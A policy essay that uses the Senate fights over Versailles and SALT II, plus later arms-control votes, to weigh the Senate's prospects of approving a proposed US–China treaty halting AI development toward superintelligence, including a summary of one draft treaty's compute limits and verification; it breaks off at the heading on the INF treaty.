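# What SALT II, the Test Ban Treaty and the Law of the Sea Suggest About Senate Approval of a US–China AI Halt

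## How the Senate approves a treaty and what an AI halt treaty would ask of it

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president makes treaties "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", and two-thirds of the senators present must agree, which is 67 if all 100 vote. Several agreements that presidents sent to the Senate could not get that many votes. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty with the Soviet Union, was shelved before a vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions. It has never voted on the Law of the Sea Convention, the main treaty on the use of the oceans.

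Some AI researchers now propose a new kind of treaty, in which the United States and China would lead an agreement to stop development towards superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work) while leaving existing AI uses available. The treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate. If the Senate that meets in January 2027 had 56 Democrats (counting allied independents) and 44 Republicans, at least 11 Republicans would have to vote for the treaty even if every Democrat did. Earlier treaties are the best evidence of how hard that would be, although none required quite the same thing of senators.

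### From signature to ratification

The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. In *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, an interview about his years drafting treaty language for senators, Rynearson calls the Senate's approval a necessary but not sufficient condition for ratification. The president may still decline to ratify a treaty after the Senate has approved it.

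The executive branch negotiates the text, and a US diplomat usually initials it. After signature the president sends the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Foreign Relations Committee. As *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (2014) explains, the committee's chairman decides whether and when to hold hearings. The committee has no duty to act, so a treaty can stop there. If the committee does act, it can send the treaty on with a favourable recommendation, an unfavourable one or none at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the remaining steps. A treaty that leaves committee goes on the Executive Calendar, the Senate's list of treaties and nominations awaiting action, and waits there for a day. The majority leader can then bring it to the floor, either by unanimous consent or through a motion that senators may not debate.

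Under its formal procedure, the Senate next considers the treaty's text, which senators may amend by simple majority, but it frequently skips this stage by unanimous consent. It then takes up the resolution of ratification, the document senators vote on to approve the treaty. They can attach three kinds of conditions to the resolution, each by simple majority: reservations, which limit what the United States accepts; understandings, which specify how it interprets a clause; and declarations, which state its policy.

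Fifty-one senators can change the terms on which the Senate approves a treaty, even though they are too few to approve it themselves. For a two-party treaty, Rynearson explains, the foreign government must also find the American action consistent with its own before the two sides exchange their instruments of ratification. Some conditions take nothing away from the other side, but one that changed what China got out of a halt treaty could win Senate votes but lead China to reject the treaty.

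Opponents can also prolong debate unless the Senate invokes cloture, a vote to limit debate that takes 60 votes, according to the legislative-news platform Legis1. For a treaty, this is usually easier than winning approval, since a president with 67 votes already has 60, but it can still take weeks of floor time. The 60 votes are three-fifths of the whole Senate, so absences do not reduce that number, though they do reduce the number needed to approve the treaty.

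### The arithmetic of two-thirds

Article II refers to senators "present", and the Senate counts only those present and voting, as long as there is a quorum. A treaty therefore passes if it gets at least twice as many yes votes as no votes.

If 64 senators favour a treaty, 36 oppose it and all of them vote, it falls three votes short of the required two-thirds. If four opponents stay away, the count is 64 to 32 and the treaty passes. An absent supporter hurts a treaty less than an absent opponent helps it. A treaty with 67 supporters and 33 opponents still passes if one supporter is absent (66 to 33) but fails if two are (65 to 33).

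One vote against a treaty therefore offsets two in favour, and the Senate's long-standing custom of "pairing" absent senators so that their absences cancel out reflects this. On treaties, two absent supporters are customarily paired with one absent opponent, according to the Government Publishing Office's *Treaties*, a chapter of the Senate's official precedents.

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. When only 90 vote, 31 are enough. A party with at least 34 seats can therefore block a treaty if its members vote together, and a president whose party has fewer than 67 seats needs votes from outside it.

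### How treaties fail

A treaty can fail because the Senate votes it down, because the president withdraws or shelves it when he expects to lose, or because it never reaches a vote. Defeat by vote is the best known of these outcomes but by far the rarest, at least in arms control. *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* (Woolf 2015), a Congressional Research Service paper, covers about 60 years and around 20 signed agreements that affected US weapons programmes or military activities. The Senate voted down only one of them, the test ban treaty. On three other occasions, it held no vote when it would probably have rejected the agreement.

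Woolf also cites an analyst's count that, over the whole of US history, the Senate has rejected 22 treaties and blocked another 108 by refusing to vote on them. She cautions that many of these dealt with trade and other economic matters, so the figures are a poor guide to how often arms treaties fail. Still, about five treaties failed without a vote for each one that was voted down. Roll calls therefore overstate how readily the Senate approves treaties, because leaders tend to keep a treaty off the floor when they expect it to lose.

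A treaty that does not get a vote in one Congress can still get one in a later Congress, whereas an ordinary bill dies when the Congress ends. Under Rule XXX, printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 112th Congress*, proceedings on a treaty lapse at the end of a Congress, but the next Congress takes them up again "as if no proceedings had previously been had thereon". A treaty still in committee stays there, and one that had reached the floor goes back to committee, which must report it again.

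Pending treaties therefore accumulate. The Senate has occasionally cleared the backlog by returning treaties to the executive branch, which takes only a majority vote. It returned numerous treaties in 1937, 1947 and 1952, including some dating from as early as 1910. Postponing a treaty indefinitely, which disposes of it for good, takes a two-thirds vote, as approval does.

Some treaties that stall in the Senate are approved later. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, in 1974, and President Ford's administration submitted it in 1976. Senators doubted that seismic instruments could measure Soviet explosions well enough, so they held no vote and called for talks on on-site monitoring. Both governments promised to respect the cap in the meantime, resumed negotiations in 1987 and signed new verification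 protocols in 1990, after which the Senate approved the treaty. According to Woolf, this was the only time in those decades that the United States reopened negotiations to meet the Senate's objections, and it delayed the treaty's entry into force by nearly 15 years. A delay that long may be tolerable for an arms treaty, but it probably wouldn't be for a halt treaty if AI kept improving in the meantime.

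### Versailles: a majority that was not enough

The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany and created the League of Nations, is an early warning to presidents. Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, negotiated it in person and took no senators with him to Paris. Republicans had won the Senate in 1918, and they objected that the League gave away too much American sovereignty. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who led the opposition, offered to approve the treaty with reservations, but Wilson refused them, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*.

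On 15 November 1919 the Senate voted to limit debate on the Treaty of Versailles, its first use of cloture. Four days later, according to the U.S. Senate's own history, it voted on the treaty twice. Lodge's resolution, with fourteen reservations, failed by 39 to 55 because Democrats loyal to Wilson and Republicans who opposed the treaty in any form voted against it. A resolution with no reservations then failed by 38 to 53, a count that matches the roll call in Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 139*. Neither version won a simple majority. But the 39 were mostly Republicans and the 38 mostly Democrats, so a large majority of the Senate voted that day for the treaty in one form or the other.

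The Senate voted again the following March, on a text that also carried reservations. The vote was 49 to 35 in favor (The New York Times, *Senate Defeats Versailles Peace Treaty with a Vote of 49 to 35*, 1920), seven short of the 56 needed for a two-thirds majority of the 84 senators voting. The Senate sent the treaty back to Wilson, and the United States never joined the League.

Lodge's opponents could have had the Treaty of Versailles with reservations if they had been willing to accept them, so the treaty failed as much from a failure to compromise as from the vote count. The two-thirds rule also gives influence to senators who want opposite things. A senator who thinks a treaty goes too far and one who thinks the conditions have weakened it too much both vote no, and it takes two yes votes to offset each no vote.

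### What a halt treaty would contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders have long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone. It includes commentary on the precedent for each article. Scher and colleagues treat the numbers in it as guesses that negotiators would revise. It is one group's draft, and a rather demanding one, but it is specific enough to show what senators would be voting on.

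The draft's central provision limits training, the computation that produces an AI model. It measures training in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Companies were already training above the ceiling when the draft appeared. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low because nobody can say in advance what scale of training becomes dangerous.

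To make the limit enforceable, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into declared, monitored facilities. The threshold is 16 because a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so hobbyists could keep their machines and cheating would be very slow. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing AI models on them, but would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify.

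The amount of computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold a year, so developers could build more capable AI without exceeding a limit on computation. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across scattered sites, and on faster chips and how to make them. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing research in the banned category. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who used to work in these fields. Medical and other specialised AI research would stay legal.

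Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system from day to day. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council that decided most things by majority, so other countries could have outvoted the United States. Senators who share the old worry about sovereignty should find the two-country council easier to accept.

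That change weakens verification. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the council's consensus, so while the council has two members, China and the United States could each refuse inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent on-site monitoring at declared facilities, protection for whistleblowers, and checks by each country's intelligence services. Whether senators find that sufficient will probably depend on how well they think satellites and informants can detect a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but are much less sure about sites with 1,000.

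Parts of this would be familiar from past arms control hearings, but most of the classic arms treaties limited weapons that governments owned. A halt treaty would bind private companies and individual researchers, with no fixed end date and possibly for decades. The technical body could also change the training thresholds later, subject to the council's veto, so senators would be approving the process for changing the thresholds as well as the initial numbers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI, forgo benefits from better systems, and hurt industry and financial markets, and that inspections might leak secrets.

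An AI halt treaty would also need more than Senate approval. Countries would have to pass laws to punish banned research, and Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Congress followed with an implementing act in 1998. In the United States, such laws would also have to pass the House of Representatives, and a ban on publishing research would invite a First Amendment challenge in court. The nearest precedent is unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

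The president chooses which agreements to submit as treaties, so he could try another legal route, such as an executive agreement or an ordinary law passed by both houses.

Scher and colleagues do not expect a vote soon. They write that the political will for the full agreement does not exist, and lay out a staged version that begins with confidence-building and transparency between governments and adds stricter limits later. They also warn that delay makes the full version harder to verify, as chips spread and training gets cheaper. The first AI treaty to reach the Foreign Relations Committee, if one does, might therefore require much less than a halt.

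## SALT II, 1979–1980: a treaty shelved before a vote

The Senate approved its early nuclear arms treaties easily. In 1963 it voted 80 to 19 for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972 it voted 88 to 2 for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against incoming missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union took nearly seven years, under three US presidents, to negotiate SALT II in their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it.

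Part of SALT II's trouble dated from 1972, when President Nixon signed both the missile-defence treaty and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Congress approved the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which takes only a majority in each house. According to *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos 1996), the freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,608 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and 740 for submarine missiles, while the United States had 1,054 and 656. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State and the Senate's best-known expert on strategic arms, won an amendment demanding equal numbers in any later treaty. The amendment didn't change the 1972 agreement, but Nixon, Ford and Carter all had to bargain for equality afterwards. Soviet negotiators resisted because they also faced British, French and Chinese weapons.

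### What SALT II limited

Carter inherited most of the treaty. In 1974, Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok to cap each side at 2,400 launchers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each with its own target). In March 1977 Carter sent his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with proposals for far deeper cuts, which he had already made public. The Soviet leaders rejected them outright, and after two more years of talks the two sides settled on terms close to those of Vladivostok.

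The 1979 treaty would have limited each country to 2,250 strategic launchers (land-based missiles, submarine missiles and long-range bombers) through 1985. Up to 1,320 of these could carry MIRVs, including at most 820 land-based missiles, the weapons that worried American planners most. Each side could introduce one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A separate protocol would have barred both countries until the end of 1981 from deploying mobile intercontinental missiles and ground- or sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The Soviet government also promised not to use its Backfire bomber as an intercontinental weapon, because some Americans thought a modified Backfire could reach most targets in the United States.

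These ceilings were high enough for the Pentagon to keep all of its roughly 2,240 launchers, Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported that spring. Moscow would have to dismantle about 250, probably old missiles from the early 1960s.

Supporters of disarmament were unimpressed. In February 1979 the Federation of American Scientists, a lobby group of about 7,000 scientists and engineers, published a newsletter called *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves*. The newsletter said the treaty "precludes hardly a single thing either side desired to do". It estimated that if the two countries froze their warheads and then cut them by 5% a year, they would need 23 years to undo the growth that the treaty and the talks had allowed. It also reported that many doves were publicly defending an agreement they privately considered a sham. Hawks, meanwhile, were looking for flaws in a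 treaty that permitted all the weapons they had asked for.

SALT II let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large SS-18 missiles and barred the United States from building anything similar. It also left room for both sides to improve the accuracy and power of their missiles, which critics thought would benefit the Soviet Union more. Carter therefore had to defend the treaty against both senators who thought it did too little and senators who thought it gave too much away, much as Wilson had with the Treaty of Versailles.

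### A majority party that could not supply the votes

In 1979 Democrats held 58 Senate seats, and an independent, Harry Byrd of Virginia, caucused with them. If all 59 had backed the treaty, Carter would have needed eight of the 41 Republicans. A president backed by 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans.

Carter could not count on his own party. In the spring of 1979, before the treaty was finished, Alan Cranston of California, the Democrats' vote counter, found 40 senators firmly in favour, ten leaning in favour, 20 firmly opposed, ten probably opposed and 20 undecided. If both sides kept the senators leaning their way, Carter needed 17 of the 20 undecided, and opponents needed only four to block the treaty. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, thought 30 or 35 senators were wavering. He was one of them, because the United States had just lost the Iranian bases from which the CIA monitored Soviet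 missile tests.

Jackson already firmly opposed the treaty. Cranston told Time that there would be "no contest" if Jackson supported it. Other Democrats who cared about defence tended to follow his lead, and they gave Republicans cover to vote no without looking partisan. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's official volume on SALT II describes Jackson as a "constant thorn" for the White House and the State Department through three administrations.

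Two years earlier, in March 1977, the Senate had confirmed Paul Warnke, a critic of high defence spending, as chief negotiator by only 58 to 40 (Voteview, *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 41*). Warnke needed only a majority, but 40 votes against a treaty would have been six more than opponents needed to defeat it. Although voting against a nominee is not the same as voting against a treaty, the result showed Carter how many senators were willing to oppose him on arms control before he had negotiated anything. During the talks, Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that everything depended on finding terms that they could both accept and "get ratified".

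Carter had also used up a good deal of goodwill on Panama. In March and April 1978 the Senate approved two treaties that would hand the Panama Canal to Panama, each by 68 to 32, one vote more than needed. Winning those votes took an enormous effort. Carter himself telephoned 15 "apparently hopeless" senators. In *Note From President Carter to Multiple Recipients*, he listed what each had said and asked for the vice president to speak to eight of them again.

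The Panama Canal treaties were unpopular with many voters, and senators who had backed them had to defend that support at home. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic majority leader, received angry letters over Panama and then a second wave over SALT II, as Brumage recounts from Byrd's papers. A senator who had already taken one risk for Carter had reason to avoid another within two years, particularly if he was up for re-election in 1980. It is hard to say how many votes SALT II lost this way, because there were plenty of objections to the treaty itself and no senator needed to give Panama as his reason.

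### The Committee on the Present Danger and the fall in public support

The best-known outside opponents belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which former officials and academics had founded in 1976 to warn the public of the Soviet military build-up. Paul Nitze, its leading voice on SALT, had helped negotiate the SALT I agreements. Eugene Rostow, who chaired its executive committee, had been a senior State Department official under Lyndon Johnson. Another member, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, testified at the Senate hearings. Nitze and Rostow were Democrats, so the White House could hardly dismiss the campaign as Republican politics. Other critics, including the retired general Daniel Graham and the Coalition for Peace Through Strength, worked alongside them. The opponents made their case in congressional testimony, speeches and the press.

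The treaty's opponents disputed more than its clauses. *SALT II* (1979), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, sets their statements next to the administration's. The administration claimed that the treaty would make war less likely because each side could plan around known limits. Nitze replied that it could make war more likely if it reinforced a mistaken belief that the United States was militarily stronger than the Soviet Union. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, estimated that the treaty would save up to $30 billion over ten years. Rostow thought such claims fanciful, because a cap on the number of weapons would push the Soviet Union to compete on quality, and matching that would cost just as much.

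The two sides also disagreed about what would happen if the Senate rejected the treaty. Carter warned that the world would see America as a warmonger and that the arms control process might collapse. Opponents quoted Georgii Arbatov, a Soviet expert on the United States, who had reportedly said that Moscow would shout for a while and then resume negotiating because talks were in both countries' interest. Neither side could prove its forecast, but Arbatov's remark made it easier for a doubtful senator to oppose the treaty, since he could tell himself he was asking for a better one.

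Most Americans knew almost nothing about SALT II. Senator Joseph Biden joked that "Half the people don't know the difference between SALT and pepper." *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt, 1982), a RAND Corporation paper, reports that in 1977 about a third of Americans had never heard of SALT, and that in January 1979 most did not know which countries were negotiating. It also cites a March 1979 poll commissioned by the Committee on the Present Danger, which found that a large majority knew nothing of substance about the treaty's provisions.

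Most Americans still favoured a SALT agreement in the abstract, with support between 67% and 80% in Harris polls from 1977 to 1979. But support for the treaty itself fell quickly once there was one to discuss. Polls by NBC and the Associated Press found the public 72% to 19% in favour in April 1979 and 50% to 40% in favour in July, but 50% to 43% against in September. Among people Gallup considered informed, supporters led opponents by three to one in March and five to three in June, and the two sides were level by September.

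Platt thinks that the Committee and its allies "seem to have been effective", and the timing fits, since the steepest fall in support came while they were campaigning hardest. But Americans were becoming more hawkish in any case. In July 1978, more of them thought that equal strength with the Soviet Union was enough than thought the United States had to be stronger. By October 1979, 49% wanted superiority and 43% were content with equality. That shift was bound to hurt a treaty whose main selling point was equality. The Committee probably helped most by giving people who were generally uneasy about Soviet power specific reasons to oppose the treaty.

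Supporters also organised. Americans for SALT, a citizens' campaign run by two former officials, pointed to the 70–80% who wanted an agreement, and the White House invited prominent citizens to briefings. Platt argues that the administration undid much of this work with its message. In late 1977 and early 1978 it chose to present the treaty as a modest step, no worse than SALT I and useful mainly because SALT III would follow. That drew attention to the treaty's shortcomings and made opponents' complaints more credible. It also weakened support among senators who should have been reliable backers, such as George McGovern and William Proxmire, who wondered why they should fight for so little. Nixon had told the country in 1972 that SALT I was vital to peace, and Platt thinks Carter should have said the same of SALT II from the start.

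Platt is partly right, but a little hard on Carter. Carter could not easily have oversold a treaty that left almost every American weapon in place, because arms controllers who read the text would have noticed. Sponsors of a halt treaty would have the opposite problem. They could honestly say that it mattered enormously, but they would have to defend large and immediate costs.

### From the signing to the committee vote

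Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty late, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Moscow had put off the summit by three or four months in annoyance at Washington's recognition of China, according to Oyos. The delay pushed the Senate debate towards the presidential election year. In May, when Vance and Brown announced that the talks were finished, Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate Republican leader, and Jackson had both predicted that the Senate would amend the treaty. NZPA-Reuter's *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* reported that amendments would almost certainly mean long new negotiations. Carter told a group of editors the same week that it was fruitless to expect the Soviet government to change its position just because American senators wanted it to. In the same remarks, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the announcement, he called the treaty the most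 important issue he would face as president, short of war.

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June. On 4 July Byrd visited Brezhnev at his holiday retreat, explained how the Senate would handle the treaty and said he had not yet decided how he would vote. The Foreign Relations Committee opened hearings a few days later, with a large bloc of senators still undecided and a floor debate expected by October, according to *S.A.L.T. push in Senate* (1979) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper that carried the agency reports.

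Some of the early doubts came from the left. The Press' *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979) quoted Edmund Muskie, a liberal Democrat, who did not believe that real reductions would be possible by 1985. McGovern wondered which new weapons the administration meant to offer to win votes. Jake Garn, a Utah Republican who opposed the treaty for quite different reasons, also complained about delay. He said supporters of SALT I had promised that SALT II would fix its flaws, and now they were promising that SALT III would fix SALT II.

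Witnesses also argued about verification, which bothered senators more than any other technical question. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, had held back his support until he could be briefed on the loss of the Iranian monitoring sites. On 25 July he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee he was now satisfied that the Soviet Union could not commit a violation large enough to affect the strategic balance without American intelligence finding out (*The SALT II Treaty*, 1979). He also warned that amendments forcing a renegotiation might undo points settled in America's favour.

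Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I and the Vladivostok accord as Nixon's and Ford's chief foreign policy adviser, testified on 31 July. Time summed up his answer to whether the Senate should approve the treaty as "Yes, but". His largest condition was that Congress and the president agree on more defence spending before the vote, and he advised the Senate to wait for the next session if the administration could not produce a programme in time. Carter had already committed to raising defence spending by 3% a year after inflation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 5%, which would probably have added more than $6 billion to the $122.7 billion planned for 1980.

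Kissinger's other conditions included a statement that the treaty did not stop America from sharing weapons technology with its allies, and a promise not to extend the protocol on cruise missiles. He also asked for a yearly report on Soviet conduct around the world, so that the Senate could vote every other year on whether to continue any arms talks then under way. None of these conditions altered the treaty's text, so none needed Soviet consent. That suited the administration, which had feared he would propose amendments Moscow could never accept. By the end of that week, Time thought the treaty's chances were noticeably better. An administration aide told the magazine, "We'll work out the dollars if that will get the treaty."

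Promises of this kind, known as safeguards, are how presidents usually win over senators who think an arms treaty weakens the country. They work because a treaty normally leaves plenty of military programmes that a president can offer to expand. SALT II left room for a new submarine missile, the mobile land-based MX missile and air-launched cruise missiles. Each safeguard made the treaty less attractive to senators like McGovern, but there were more votes to win on the hawkish side. A president seeking approval of an AI halt could offer more spending on intelligence, conventional forces or the existing AI systems that the treaty would leave alone. He could not offer what hawkish senators would most want, a faster American programme in the banned technology.

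The recovery ended in late August, when Frank Church, the committee's chairman, who faced a hard re-election campaign in Idaho, announced that American intelligence had identified a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. Soviet troops had been on the island since the early 1960s, but the news set the treaty back for much of September. Although the brigade had nothing to do with missile launchers or how to count them, it gave senators a reason to link the treaty to Soviet behaviour elsewhere, which Carter had tried hard to prevent.

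Guidry (1979), in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*, reported for the Washington Star that Byrd had come out strongly for the treaty in late October, after Carter assured him in writing that he would press ahead with the MX and new cruise missiles. The same day, in a closed session, the Foreign Relations Committee voted down two proposals from Glenn that would have sent negotiators back to Moscow. One would have barred the Soviet Union from impeding American monitoring of its missile tests. The other, which lost 10 to 5, would have required advance notice of intercontinental missile tests inside Soviet territory.

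By then Church could rely on eight votes in a committee of nine Democrats and six Republicans. In November the committee sent the treaty to the full Senate by a vote of 9 to 6. That was 60%, less than the two-thirds the treaty would need on the floor.

### Running out of time

Byrd had hoped to hold the floor debate by the end of the year. But the Senate was busy with energy bills and a tax on oil profits, and from 4 November Iranian militants were holding American hostages in Tehran. The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979) reported that by the start of December neither the treaty's supporters nor its opponents expected a debate before January. Both sides agreed that each delay helped the opponents. The debate would now run into the presidential primaries, and Baker was a candidate for the Republican nomination.

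The treaty also faced opposition in the Armed Services Committee, which could not approve or block it but had influence on defence matters. Opponents leaked a draft staff report that sharply criticised the treaty, and claimed that many of the committee's 17 members would endorse it. At least one of the supposed backers, Robert Morgan, a Democrat from North Carolina, said he would oppose the report. The committee nevertheless produced a hostile report. According to Edward Rowny, a retired general who had served on the negotiating team and then testified against the treaty, the committee's members listed more than a dozen serious errors that had to be corrected before they would vote for it.

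A letter from 19 undecided senators was in some ways more important, because these were the people Carter had to persuade. They raised concerns about the treaty's terms and the shifting military balance. In *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter, 1979), he thanked them for praising his defence spending plans and offered to start meeting them soon. Eleven were Republicans, including John Warner, Pete Domenici and John Danforth. Eight were Democrats, including Lloyd Bentsen of Texas and Sam Nunn of Georgia, the party's rising authority on defence.

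Without those eight Democrats and Jackson, Carter would have had at most 50 votes on his own side and would have needed 17 Republicans. According to the Office of the Historian, planning how to answer the letter became a main theme of the administration's internal papers on ratification. The letter also gave Carter an opening of sorts, because its signatories had not announced that they would vote no and they wanted something he had already begun to offer.

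Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate. The White House (1980) explained that he still believed the treaty was in the country's interest, but that the invasion made it inappropriate to consider it for the time being. The treaty stayed on the Senate's calendar. Carter and Byrd both made a point of saying that it had not been withdrawn, though many accounts say it was.

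### Did Afghanistan kill the treaty?

Carter's request came six and a half months after the signing, and people already disagreed about what had ended the treaty's chances. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980), in the *New York Times*, reported that officials and members of Congress saw the request as an admission that the treaty could no longer pass. But informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by the *Times*, had pointed to a serious possibility of defeat before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. Democratic leaders had urged Carter to ask for the delay so that Republicans could not claim to have forced him into it. Ronald Reagan, then seeking the Republican nomination, said that Afghanistan had given Carter a convenient way to avoid losing.

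Rowny was blunter, recalling in an interview years later that the administration had about 55 votes, a majority but well short of what it needed, and that the treaty had been "dead in the water" for months before the invasion. He had good contacts in the Senate, but he was also one of the treaty's leading critics and went on to advise Reagan, so his figure should be treated with some caution. Still, it is fairly close to other counts. Cranston counted 50 likely supporters in the spring, and a few converts such as Byrd would bring the total to about 55.

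The Washington Star's October report was a sign of growing support in the committee. On the floor, however, one of Guidry's Senate sources thought the outcome "too close to call", and even the treaty's supporters admitted that it was in serious trouble. Oyos describes the position in December in almost the same words. A treaty vote is too close to call when about 34 senators are opposed, so the phrase is compatible with 55 firm supporters and ten or more undecided senators.

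Unlike Rowny, Brzezinski blamed Soviet conduct, although he dated the damage to an earlier crisis. He used to say that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", a region of the Horn of Africa where Cuban troops had intervened with Soviet arms in 1978. Platt thinks that the administration could have won approval with better political management, and that its mistakes before the signing left the treaty so weak that Soviet behaviour could end its chances.

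Gallup's informed respondents were evenly split on the treaty in September 1979 and still evenly split, at 26% each, in March 1980. The December invasion did not make the treaty noticeably less popular, because most of the damage had been done by the autumn, but it made a yes vote harder to defend. Before the invasion, a senator like Nunn could vote yes and point to a larger defence budget won in return. Afterwards, any senator who voted yes would have seemed to be rewarding Moscow.

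Carter probably did not have 67 votes in December 1979, and he might never have got them. He could have reached 67 by adding about two-thirds of the 19 letter-writers to Rowny's 55, if few of the 19 were already among the 55. That would have been difficult but not unrealistic, and Carter had started bargaining with the letter-writers ten days before the invasion of Afghanistan. The invasion ended a campaign that was losing but still had this one plausible way to win.

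In the six months after Carter and Brezhnev signed it, SALT II ran into a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba, the Iran hostage crisis and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, none of them about nuclear weapons. A US–China halt treaty would be similarly exposed to outside events while it awaited a vote, and could meet a confrontation over Taiwan or a large cyberattack. Its supporters would do well to secure most of the 67 votes they need before the signing, which Carter had not done.

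### Keeping to a treaty that was never ratified

The two countries kept to SALT II's main limits anyway. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Carter, Brezhnev and then Reagan each said he would observe the treaty. Reagan had attacked it throughout his campaign, and in a Harris poll soon after his election, 64% agreed with him that it should be scrapped and negotiations started again. When Carter met Reagan on 20 November 1980, he set out the advantages of honouring its terms, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, which draws on Carter's memoirs. Reagan's administration kept to those terms through the early 1980s while it sought a different agreement.

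In February 1979, before SALT II was signed, the Federation of American Scientists predicted that both governments would observe it even without Senate approval, because it ruled out so little that either side wanted to do. The federation pointed to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which both governments were observing although the Senate had not approved it. It also noted that approval takes two-thirds of the Senate, while a president who only wants to stay within a treaty's limits needs just enough votes in Congress to stop opponents from funding weapons that would break them.

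The arrangement lasted until 1986, shortly after the treaty would have expired. In May Reagan, who accused the Soviet Union of violations, announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits. The treaty allowed a combined total of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs and bombers with cruise missiles, and in November the Air Force exceeded that ceiling by fitting cruise missiles to one more B-52. No court or foreign government could hold Reagan to a treaty that the United States had never ratified, and he did not need the Senate's permission to leave it.

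A halt treaty that stalled in the Senate would be much harder to follow informally than SALT II was. To keep to SALT II, each government only had to limit its own weapons, and satellites could count most of the launchers. An AI halt would depend on private companies already doing the work it would ban. A president could ask them to stop and use any existing legal powers over chips and exports, but anything stronger would have to wait for Congress. China would also have to decide whether to halt its own work based on an American promise that the next president could drop.

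## Arms control treaties the Senate approved, 1988–1997

After Carter asked Byrd to delay the SALT II debate, the Senate did not vote on an arms treaty with Moscow for more than eight years. In May 1988 it approved one by 93 to 5, and it rejected no arms treaty over the next nine years. Only the last of the five main votes in that period met serious opposition.

| Treaty and date of vote | Vote | Signed under | President at the vote | Senate majority | Republicans against | Democrats against |
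|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, May 1988 | 93–5 | Reagan | Reagan | Democratic | 4 | 1 |
| Threshold Test Ban, September 1990 | 98–0 | Nixon; new protocol under Bush | Bush | Democratic | 0 | 0 |
| START I, October 1992 | 93–6 | Bush | Bush | Democratic | 5 | 1 |
| START II, January 1996 | 87–4 | Bush | Clinton | Republican | 4 | 0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, April 1997 | 74–26 | Bush | Clinton | Republican | 26 | 0 |

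The United States signed all five treaties under Republican presidents. That could explain why they passed, since Republican senators are reluctant to vote against their own party's work. But most of the treaties also had far better verification than SALT II, and the Senate voted on them when the Cold War was ending or already over.

### INF: a Republican president and a Democratic Senate

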